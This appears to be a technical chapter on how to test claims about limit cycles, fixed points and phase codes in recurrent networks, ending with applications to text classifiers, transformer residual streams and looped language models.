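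In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) found loops in a task with no gait or clock. They trained simulated insects to find the source of a smell carried by shifting wind. Each insect had a plain recurrent network of 64 units and sensed the local odour and the wind relative to its heading.

After losing the smell for more than about a second, the agents flew in spirals or swung from side to side, and their hidden states followed a roughly repeating loop. While they were tracking the smell, their hidden activity formed a funnel-like shape. The researchers saw both patterns in four of the five agents they analysed. The loops arose within single episodes of at most 12 seconds, so resets between episodes can't explain them.

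Every unit in Singh and colleagues' networks uses tanh, so with a constant input the update maps the cube of states between $-1$ and 1 continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the update must have at least one fixed point in that cube. Singh and colleagues report finding none, and take this as a difference from earlier work, but the fixed point may be unstable or far from the states the agent visits.

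The evidence that the loop attracts nearby states is also limited. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, shows the loop for one unsuccessful episode, on principal components fitted to that episode. The arrows follow the recorded path and don't show where neighbouring states would go.

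A lost agent receives no odour, but it still receives a rhythmic input because the wind reaches it from a different side as it turns. If its hidden state kept circling when the sensed wind was held constant, the network would be generating the search rhythm itself. If the state came to rest, the cycle would depend on the agent's turning.

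## What would show that the network uses the dynamics in the plot?

A network can have a genuine limit cycle that doesn't store its memory, as some of Ghazizadeh and Ching's networks did. So even after a Poincaré map has confirmed a cycle, we need to separate three claims about the plot:

- It describes the activity, meaning that the states and arrows in it are accurate.
- It predicts behaviour, meaning that we can work out the network's answers to new inputs from positions in the plot.
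- The network depends on what it shows, meaning that moving the state changes the answer in the way the plot implies.

A direction in state space can carry information about a stimulus without affecting the network's behaviour. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) trained 50-unit networks to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. A linear decoder could read the motion from the hidden state even on colour trials, but pushing the activity along the decoder's direction hardly changed the network's choices. A push of the same size along a direction found by their own method, described below, shifted the choices on motion trials.

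### Predicting answers to new inputs

To test whether a phase code predicts the network's answers, we can measure the period, the phase shift each input causes and the output at each phase, then use only these measurements to calculate the answers to new sequences. Murray did part of this when he added the mean shifts for three digits to predict where trials would end on the loop.

Agreement with the network's answers isn't enough, however. If a network adds modulo 3 correctly on 96% of trials, ordinary arithmetic also predicts 96% of its answers, without any reference to a cycle. The useful cases are those where arithmetic and the cycle give different predictions:

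- Read the output half a period late. If the answer depends on phase, many answers should change, although the sum is the same.
- Use half-strength digits. They have no meaning in arithmetic, but we can measure their phase shifts and predict the output.
- Look at the network's mistakes. Noise should have moved the phase towards the wrong cluster on those trials.

These tests can still succeed if the phase merely varies together with whatever the network really uses. Ruling that out requires an intervention.

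### Restricting the hidden state

If a network needs only the first $k$ principal components, it should still work when we remove the others after every step:

$$h(t+1) = m + V_k V_k^\top \big(F(h(t),u(t)) - m\big).$$

Here $m$ is the mean hidden state and the columns of $V_k$ are the first $k$ components. With $k=2$, this is the re-projected system from the section on vector fields. With $k=N$, it is the original network. Plotting task accuracy against $k$ shows how many components are enough to perform the task, and random subspaces of the same dimension provide a control.

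*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* reports a test of this kind on a network that moves a simulated animal along a track. The animal has to stop in a reward zone, which is unmarked on half of the trials. Four components were enough to track the animal's location, but the network needed 15 to collect over 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 to do so at speeds that weren't in the training data. The number of components a network appears to use therefore depends on the inputs in the test.

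A component's explained variance was a poor guide to its importance. The sixth component explained only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it reduced performance on unmarked trials by 93%. The activity stayed within its usual range during this test, so an abnormal state is unlikely to explain the drop.

The researchers also held the first two components at their values for a chosen location. When that location was far from the reward zone, the animal didn't stop anywhere. When it was in or just before the zone, the animal stopped all along the track. This is good evidence that the network uses its position in the PC plane, but not that it has a limit cycle. The activity forms a loop in that plane, but a fixed-point search found a single attractor ahead of the represented location while the animal moved, and a line of fixed points that held the location when the animal stopped.

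Another test is to simplify the connections. With only the five strongest modes of its connection matrix, the network still earned over 75% of the rewards, but it needed at least 224 modes to earn over 99%. Among other things, the weak modes corrected errors in the location estimate one step after a sudden change of speed.

Restriction can produce both false negatives and false positives. An oblique network may depend on its cycle but fail at $k=2$ because its output lies in the components we removed. A restricted network may also succeed using dynamics that the full network lacks. In the four-unit example from the section on vector fields, the re-projected system circled forever although the full network came to rest.

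Instead of removing the remaining components, we can randomise them by copying their values from other trials. This keeps each component within its normal range but breaks its connection with the current trial. The network that stores a bit does so by circling at a height of either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ relative to the PC plane. Restricting it to the plane leaves it on the saddle cycle between the two memories. Copying the height from another trial makes it give that trial's answer, which also shows that the height stores the bit. In a similar test, Li and colleagues randomised most of an agent's copied state without slowing the agent down.

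### Moving the state along the cycle

A phase code makes a more specific prediction. If adding 1 advances the phase by 120 degrees, moving the state forward by 120 degrees should also add 1 to the total. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* reports shifts caused by digits, but no experiment that moves the state directly. One could do it as follows:

1. Stop a trial between two digits.
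2. Run a copy of the network ahead without digits for a third of a period. If the period is 30 steps, that is ten steps.
3. Put the copy's hidden state into the original trial at the point where it stopped.
4. Continue with the remaining digits and compare the answer with the prediction.

The shift should come before the last digit, because jumping ten steps ahead after that digit has exactly the same effect as reading the output ten steps late. An earlier shift also tests whether the phase shift caused by a later digit adds to the one we impose.

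Murray's task makes it easy to overestimate success, because the output shows only whether the remainder is zero:

| Remainder without the shift | Normal output | Predicted remainder | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

An intervention that broke the network so that it always answered −1 would match the prediction for two of the three remainders. In Murray's balanced test set, where half of the sums are multiples of 3, it would match on about 75% of trials. An intervention is much less likely to change the answer from −1 to +1 by accident.

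Jumping ahead by a full period is a good control because it should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, the network may be using something that varies with time but doesn't repeat, such as a slow decay. For smaller jumps, the predicted effect depends on the size of the jump. With the cosine readout given earlier for Murray's card network, the output should change sign about 75 degrees from the centre of the valid cluster.

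*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) describes a related experiment on how networks determine when to stop. Five 128-unit tanh networks each read eight symbols and an instruction to copy them two, three or four times, then output an end marker. They received no input while copying, so the hidden state alone determined when they stopped. Hidden states with the same symbols and the same number of steps left were close together, whatever the original instruction. Their average distance was about a sixth of the distance between states one copy apart.

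Dräger used one set of sequences to learn a map from a state with $n$ copies left to the corresponding state with $n-1$ left, then applied the map between two copies in new sequences. Dräger did not change the network.

| Change to the hidden state | Stopped one copy earlier | Symbols correct | Entire output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned map | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| average change for that count and copy | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
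| map learned from shuffled target states | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0% |

The shuffled control stopped at the intended step almost half the time, even though its symbols were no better than chance, so stopping time alone would have been a misleading measure of success. The second row shows that much of the change is the same for every sequence. But the learned map acts on all 128 dimensions, so, as Dräger notes, it doesn't isolate the count as a separate variable.

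Learning the map on other sequences matters. Copying the whole hidden state from a trial with one fewer copy left would have guaranteed success, because the state determines everything the network does next. For the same reason, a full-state transplant can't show which part of the state matters.

Dräger also trained linear state space models, whose hidden state consists of 64 planes that each rotate and scale at a fixed rate. These models can't have limit cycles, but the relative phases of the planes still determined when the models stopped. Rotating the count-related part of the state independently in each plane, without changing its length, reduced correct stopping to between 1.5% and 4.7%, while at least 99.9% of the copied symbols were still correct. So a successful phase intervention can show that phase matters without showing that the network has a limit cycle.

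### States the network never visits

All of these interventions can push a network into states it would never reach by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens when we replace coordinates one at a time. Suppose the normal states form a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre.

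Such a state can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0, h_1+h_2-1.5)$ outputs zero everywhere on the circle, where $h_1+h_2$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, but it outputs 0.5 at $(1,1)$. If that unit affects the answer, the intervention could produce the predicted change through a pathway that the network never uses during the task. Grant and colleagues call such cases "pernicious" because they appear to confirm the hypothesis. Other departures are harmless, for example when the next layer of weights cancels them.

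Rotating the state only within the PC plane can cause the same problem. On the curve $(\cos t, \sin t, 0.2\cos 2t)$, the state at 0 degrees is $(1, 0, 0.2)$. Rotating its first two coordinates by 120 degrees leaves the third at 0.2, but the curve's third coordinate at 120 degrees is −0.1. The rotated state is therefore off the cycle, and the network may return to the cycle at a different phase from the one we intended. Running a copy of the network ahead avoids this, because the copy follows the network's own dynamics.

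As with the grid states of a quiver plot, a useful check is to measure each altered state's distance to its nearest recorded state in all $N$ dimensions and compare it with the usual distances between recorded states. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because the hypothesis may be right but the altered state may be too unusual for the network to respond normally.

### What can a simpler model add?

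A hand-built model, such as Murray's sine model, can show that a mechanism is sufficient, but not that a trained network uses it. Many mechanisms can produce similar curves, so a qualitative match is weak evidence. A model is more convincing if we derive its parameters from the trained weights and if it predicts numbers that we didn't use to build it. We can also test its parts separately by intervening on the network, as Torre and colleagues did when they silenced the kick neurons in their noise-driven networks.

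Langdon and Engel developed a systematic way to connect a small model with a large network's weights. They approximate the hidden state by $h \approx Qx$, where $x$ is the state of a small "latent circuit" and the columns $q_i$ of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The small circuit follows

$$\dot x = -x + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{rec}}x + w_{\text{in}}u),$$

and must also produce the correct output. The fit uses the large network's activity and behaviour but not its connection matrix $W$. If the small circuit describes the large network exactly, then under some further assumptions

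$$w_{\text{rec}} = Q^\top W Q.$$

The researchers can therefore check the small circuit against weights that played no part in the fit.

The circuit fitted to the colour and motion task had eight nodes, two each for context, colour, motion and choice. It explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test data. Each context node inhibited the nodes for the stimulus that was irrelevant in that context. The transformed weights of the full network had a correlation of 0.89 with the circuit's connections.

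The formula also gives a way to alter the full network. Because the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular, adding a multiple of $q_i q_j^\top$ to $W$ changes only the latent connection from node $j$ to node $i$. When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes, colour began to influence the full network's choices on motion trials, as the small circuit had predicted. Weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node made right choices less common on colour trials.

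These interventions are much stronger evidence than the good fit. As a further control, the researchers shuffled the network's activity across trial conditions and fitted new circuits to it. These circuits still did the task accurately, but their connections varied more, so the task alone didn't determine the original circuit's connections.

With this method, the relationship between the weights is only approximate when the fit is imperfect, and the researcher has to choose the number of nodes. The colour and motion task also doesn't need a rhythm. To explain a phase code, the small circuit would have to generate the cycle itself. Weakening the corresponding connections in the full network should then change the period or stop the rhythm.

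### AlgZoo and the meaning of full understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, asks for much more than a successful intervention. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton presented in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones are recurrent ReLU networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

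ARC treats an explanation as a way to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without simply running it on examples. One way to judge an explanation is to compare the estimate's error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. ARC's definition of full understanding uses a stricter measure, "surprise accounting", which adds up the bits in every surprising fact the explanation relies on, plus whatever is still surprising about the accuracy after the explanation. The total should be no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

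The smallest example has two hidden units, ten parameters and two inputs. ARC's explanation uses the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), comparisons between coefficients in four regions of the input space (4 bits), and two near-equalities accurate to about one part in 2,048 (22 bits). These 40 bits are enough to predict an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate.

The next network has four hidden units, 32 parameters and three inputs, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would take too many bits, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand this network, but are less sure than they are about the smaller one.

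They haven't managed this for a network with 16 hidden units, 432 parameters and ten inputs, which is right 95.3% of the time. They do understand some of its parts. Two units, for instance, approximately follow

$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-b).$$

If $a$ and $b$ start at zero and the inputs are 1, 3 and 2, $(a,b)$ becomes $(0,1)$, then $(1,2)$, then $(3,0)$. The sum $a+b$ is always the largest input so far, or zero if every input has been negative. Other units compute the maximum with one input left out, which helps identify the second-largest input.

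Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. However, it has 22 hidden units, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 units to them. They also couldn't account for the errors in their approximations, so they had only a partial description of the trained network and no adequate estimate of how accurate that description was.

This standard is stricter than we need for deciding whether a network uses a cycle. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it, whereas a PC plot is meant to help people understand the network. But requiring a number is still useful, because it exposes gaps that we could miss in a plausible story.

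### A phase wheel with a correction

Readers of ARC's forum post tried to explain the 432-parameter network. One reader explained the activity of four units with an $R^2$ of 0.992, using the running maximum, the second-largest value so far and the time since the maximum appeared. Martin Keane proposed an explanation of the whole readout in terms of a rotation.

In Keane's account, the hidden state follows a spiral, which he calls a "phase wheel", and the output weights convert its angle into a score for each position. The angle at the end can show how long ago an important input arrived, which determines its position because the list always has ten numbers.

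The network also has to distinguish the largest input from the second-largest. If the two swap places, the main spiral looks the same, so the angle alone can't settle which position to report. Keane found a smaller difference between the final states, about a quarter of the size of the spiral. If $m$ is the position of the largest input and $s$ that of the second-largest, the difference has the form

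$$f(m) - f(s).$$

Swapping the positions of the largest and second-largest inputs reverses the sign of the correction. Through the output weights, the correction lowers the score of the largest input's position and raises that of the second-largest. It lies in nearly the same few dimensions as the spiral, so a PC plot could contain both but clearly show only the larger one.

The phase wheel can't be a limit cycle, because a limit cycle has no other closed orbits right next to it. Like the update rule that Torre and colleagues print, these ReLU networks have no constant offsets, so without input, any closed orbit would have slightly larger and smaller copies beside it. The network also doesn't need a fixed radius, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. The spiral can therefore grow or shrink without changing the answer.

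Keane's account explains how a rotation could encode position and how a small correction could select the right one of two positions, but it doesn't explain the network's errors. Those errors depend on the smaller inputs, since accuracy rose from 95.3% to 100% when he set every input except the largest two to zero. His later formula for the final state includes only the largest two. An accuracy estimate of 100% would be off by 4.7 percentage points, which is also the typical error of an estimate made by running the network on 20 random lists.

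A commenter asked Keane to turn the account into an estimate of accuracy, and to derive its correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The request follows from what ARC means by a mechanistic estimate, which can't rest on the assumption that a correlation seen in some examples will hold in others.

Keane then worked out which ReLU units are active after a large input. With that pattern fixed, the remaining steps can be written as a single matrix. This brings the account closer to the weights, but it requires a different matrix for each pair of positions. The largest eigenvalues of these matrices have magnitudes of 0.76 to 1.05 when the largest input comes first, and 1.37 to 2.91 when it comes second. This difference complicates the original picture of one spiral shared by both orders.

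Keane also removed units and found that almost every removal greatly reduced accuracy. This shows that the units matter, but not that the network reads position from the angle. To test that directly, an experimenter could rotate the main spiral by the angle between two neighbouring positions and check whether the answer moves by one position. The correction lies in almost the same plane, so rotating the whole plane would rotate the correction too. The experimenter would therefore have to subtract the correction, rotate the spiral, and then add the correction for the new positions.

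## Does the method work on language models?

Recurrent networks that classify text read it one word at a time, so researchers can search them for fixed points in the usual way. Today's language models are transformers, and most of them pass each word through a stack of different layers instead of applying one rule repeatedly. Looped models, a newer kind, reuse the same layers, so researchers can apply the method to them.

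### Adding up evidence in text

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to judge whether a review was positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the first two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 slow points, spread along a curve that lined up with the readout. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve and words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

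Close to one of these points, a word $x$ read $k$ steps before the end changes the final state by about

$$J^k J_{\text{in}}\,x,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian with respect to the hidden state and $J_{\text{in}}$ the Jacobian with respect to the input. Along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the effect shrinks by a factor of $\lambda^k$. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, which means an eigenvalue of about 0.999, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so its first word keeps 84% of its effect along the slowest direction but only 17% along the next two.

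The networks showed no sign of a cycle. When the researchers started them from typical states and gave them no input, their hidden states almost stopped changing within a few steps. A cycle would also suit the task badly. Reviews vary in length, so if a phase kept advancing through neutral words, the network would give different answers for the same evidence. A total of positive and negative words also shouldn't wrap around, because adding positive words to a positive review shouldn't make it negative.

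Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) extended this to more than two categories in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*. They began with a toy language that had one evidence word per category and one neutral word. With three categories, the hidden states filled an equilateral triangle, and two components captured over 97% of the variance. Two dimensions are enough because only the differences between the three scores matter. For example, reading one evidence word of each kind leaves the ranking unchanged. In general, $N$ categories need $N-1$ dimensions, and the states fill a simplex, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

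Networks trained to classify news articles into three topics formed a less regular triangle, with slow points throughout. Related labels can reduce the number of dimensions in which a network accumulates evidence. Networks that predicted ratings from one to five stars used two dimensions instead of four.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) applied the approach to requests to virtual assistants, such as adding a song to a playlist. On a dataset with equal numbers of each kind of request, trajectories ended in separate outer regions of state space, each aligned with the readout for its category. The fixed points were less orderly than in the earlier studies. The networks shared a solution, but the number of attractors and saddles depended on the network's settings and on whether it was an LSTM or a GRU, so the fixed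 points alone are unlikely to explain that solution.

On a second dataset, the clusters for rare requests degraded. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues distinguish two possible faults, clusters that overlap and clusters that don't line up with the readout. The distinction is useful because retraining the readout could fix poor alignment but generally not overlap.

### Every word changes the vector field

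A network with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has a different update rule for each word, and it rarely applies the same rule twice in a row. A vector field drawn for one word shows how the hidden state would move if the text repeated that word indefinitely, and a field drawn for zero input shows how it would move if the text stopped.

Aitken and colleagues studied only fixed points at zero input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tried the average of all word inputs and got the same results, but that average was within 0.008 of zero, so it was hardly an independent check. Their better evidence came from comparing the linear model's next state with the network's at every step of many test reviews. The error was usually small, though the comparison tested only one step at a time.

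The zero-input picture works for these tasks because most words are nearly neutral. It can fail badly when words change how the network updates its memory. For example, suppose a unit multiplies its state by the input, $h' = xh$, where half the words have $x = 1$ and half have $x = -1$. Starting from $h = 1$, the state records indefinitely whether the number of words with $x = -1$ so far is odd or even. At the average input, $x = 0$, the state drops to zero in one step, so the plot shows a network with no memory. Averaging the arrows over all words produces the same misleading plot.

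Negation is a real case of this kind. In the linear account, the effects of words add up, so "good" has the same effect on the state after "not" as after "very". Aitken and colleagues describe later work by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, who found that a modifier such as "not" moves the state into an additional subspace, where the network processes subsequent words differently. To see this in a quiver plot, we would have to draw the field for "good" starting from states that the network reaches after "not".

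### Treating a transformer's depth as time

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list twice, first through attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through a small feedforward network. If we treat layers as time steps, the residual stream traces a trajectory:

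$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The method is hard to apply to language models because each layer has its own weights, which the subscript on $f$ indicates. One layer can leave a state unchanged and the next can move it, and a path that returns to an earlier state won't necessarily repeat.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. They recorded these numbers before each half of each layer, which gave 64 time steps. They then plotted each number against its rate of change across layers and counted how often the path turned. The average was 10.7 turns, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They likened the paths to unstable periodic orbits.

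The turns are much weaker evidence than that name suggests, because any smooth signal that rises and falls, such as the single bump described earlier, traces a loop when plotted against its own rate of change. Ten or eleven turns in 64 steps would mean the signal rises and falls about every six steps. Many series with no periodic orbit could do that and beat the shuffled control.

Fernando and Guitchounts also drew a quiver plot on the PC plane by replacing the model's activity at one of several layers with each lifted grid state. The arrows showed how the state moved over the next 12 half-layers. States inserted at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to move back towards the normal path, while those inserted at the first or last layer often ended up far from it. In the paper's discussion, however, they say that recovery was strongest in the lower layers. They acknowledge that such large jumps may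 not show how the model responds to subtler changes. The mean state used for lifting was also taken across all layers. Because activity grows with depth, a lifted state may be unlike anything the chosen layer normally receives.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) later examined the layers one at a time. They computed exact Jacobians for Llama and two other language models and found that about 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which rotate the state. That figure alone doesn't show that the models learned this rotation, because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% are complex.

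The comparison with an untrained model is more informative. One score measures how much the directions that a layer amplifies most overlap with the directions it maps them to. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and close to 0 for a pure rotation. Training lowered it from 0.95 to 0.65 in OLMo's middle layers. But the leading output directions of one layer overlapped with the leading input directions of the next about as much as expected by chance. A rotation in one layer therefore doesn't generally continue in the next, whereas it would if the model applied the same map again.

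### Looped models

In a looped model, the same block of layers processes its own output many times. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. Two initial layers turn the text into a fixed input $e$. A block of four layers then updates a state that starts from random numbers,

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}),$$

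and two final layers turn the last state into a prediction. The number of repetitions varied during training, with a mean of about 32. Because $e$ stays the same throughout, this is a recurrent network with constant input, and each text has one vector field.

However, the state $s$ covers every token, so a text of 100 tokens has a state of 528,000 numbers. Because each token's update depends on the tokens before it, a plot of one token's path shows a system whose input keeps changing until the earlier tokens settle. Huang, Shi and colleagues found in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) that tokens settle after different numbers of repetitions, and that later tokens can settle before earlier ones.

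Geiping and colleagues plotted the paths of selected tokens on the first six principal components. Many converged to a point. The token "3", in a question about a three-egg omelette, traced an orbit visible in all three pairs of components. Other tokens, such as "wrong" in another prompt, drifted steadily in one direction, and the team called these "sliders". The same patterns appeared from different random starting states, which is good evidence that the model and the text produce them, rather than the starting state. The team suggested that orbits might help with arithmetic and sliders might count repetitions, but didn't test either idea by changing the state.

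### How common are the orbits?

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 repetitions on school mathematics problems and measured how far each state was from the previous one. Three of the models settled quickly: Huginn, Parcae, and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to use a loop. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

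They then classified the tokens of two models one by one. A token counted as having reached a fixed point if at least 90% of the states they examined had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more to the final state. Otherwise they looked for a regular oscillation or a steady trend. Almost every token in Huginn reached a fixed point, though the instructions placed before the problem made a difference:

| Text before the problem | Huginn tokens that didn't reach a fixed point |
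|---|---|
| nothing | 0.02% |
| short instruction about mathematics | 0.01% |
| long description of a persona | 0.14% |
| padding of the same length as the persona | 0.05% |

The long description is the one Geiping's team used for its orbit plots. In the converted Llama, the share rounded to zero for every prompt. Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact percentages depend on thresholds they chose by eye. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so a small orbit could pass as a fixed point. Large, lasting orbits are still clearly rare, and because the test problems were arithmetic, such orbits can't be Huginn's usual way of doing arithmetic.

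The same paper describes a "cyclic trajectory" that is easy to confuse with a limit cycle. When the whole block has reached a fixed point, the state still changes from layer to layer within the block and returns to its starting value at the end. For instance, if one layer computes $x/2 + 1$ and the next computes $x/2$, the pair maps $2/3$ to itself, but the value between the two layers is $4/3$. A plot of the state after every layer alternates endlessly between $2/3$ and $4/3$, even though the state after each full pass through the block is always $2/3$. The loop in the paper's principal-component plot of the converted Llama is of this kind.

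### Do oscillations help or delay the answer?

Many looped models circle or alternate on their way to a fixed point. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) added loops to three parts of a small language model. The steps shrank within five to ten repetitions, and late in training each step typically pointed about 50 to 60 degrees away from the previous one. The paths looked like spirals on a PC plot, as expected near an attracting fixed point with complex eigenvalues. Pappone and colleagues call their evidence observational.

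Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, intervened instead. They studied two looped models that solve puzzles. Near its fixed points, one model's state alternated from side to side, and the other's spiralled inwards. If an oscillation shrinks by a factor $r$ per step and everything else shrinks faster, the time needed to get within a small distance $\delta$ of the fixed point is roughly

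$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln r}.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, this takes about 10 steps for $r = 0.5$ and 66 steps for $r = 0.9$, so one slowly decaying oscillation can delay the settling of the whole state.

To test this, they waited until the state was close to a fixed point, removed only its oscillating part, and let the unmodified model continue. The rest of the state settled sooner, by about the number of steps they would expect from the Jacobian at the fixed point, and the answer stayed the same. But when they kept suppressing the alternation in the first model before its answer had stabilised, performance fell. So the same oscillation can support the computation early on and only delay its end later. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) says there is mixed evidence that looped models carry out a hidden chain of reasoning, and a principal-component plot of an oscillation isn't enough to show whether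 they do.

### What decides whether a loop settles?

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that the usual eigenvalue test for an attracting fixed point also applies to looped models. Feeding the input back in at every repetition helps a model pass this test. Blayney and colleagues found that, before training, every design they tested was unstable without this repeated input. They also trained versions of Parcae in which a single number set how much of the old state carried over. At 0.25, the models remained stable far beyond the number of repetitions used in training, but at 1.0 the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

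Training also matters. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five repetitions and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by over 25% when training had adjusted the weights through all five repetitions, but by at most 2% when it had adjusted them through only the last two. Ouro has no repeated input and was trained with a fixed four repetitions, and either of these could contribute to its drift. Huang and colleagues count states that have almost stopped as fixed points, and treat a token as settled once it changes by less than 2% per repetition. A state that moved 1% of its original length in the same direction each time would count as settled, but would travel 64% of that length in 64 repetitions.

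Looped models with the same design and training can differ in their dynamics. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained tiny models with a 16-number state to decide whether an input $h$ was positive or negative and remember the answer. Kim then started each network at the fixed point for the wrong answer and increased the evidence against it. Ten networks with different initial weights all had perfect accuracy, but they responded differently to this test. In five, the fixed point met a saddle and vanished, in one it became unstable through a rotation, and in one it persisted. The other three had no second stable answer to begin with.

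Where the fixed point vanishes, the dynamics along the critical direction $u$ are approximately

$$u' = u + g\varepsilon + b u^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the input is past the critical value, and $g$ and $b$ come from derivatives of the trained map. Just below that value, the stable point's largest eigenvalue is $1 - 2\sqrt{gb|\varepsilon|}$. Just above it, the state needs about $\pi / (2\sqrt{gb\varepsilon})$ steps to get away from where the point used to be. At equal distances on either side, the number of steps times the gap between the eigenvalue and 1 should therefore equal $\pi$, whatever $g$ and $b$ are. Across seven networks, Kim measured 3.146, with a standard deviation of 0.017. Here fixed-point analysis predicts how long a looped model takes to change its answer, with nothing fitted to the measured times.

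In the network that became unstable through a rotation, a complex pair of eigenvalues passed magnitude 1 at an angle of 0.151 radians, or about 42 repetitions per turn. Over a narrow range of inputs, the state then neither settled nor escaped in 250,000 repetitions. A newly formed attracting closed curve would behave this way, but the motion could also be more complicated. Starting from several nearby states and computing the Lyapunov exponents would help distinguish these possibilities.
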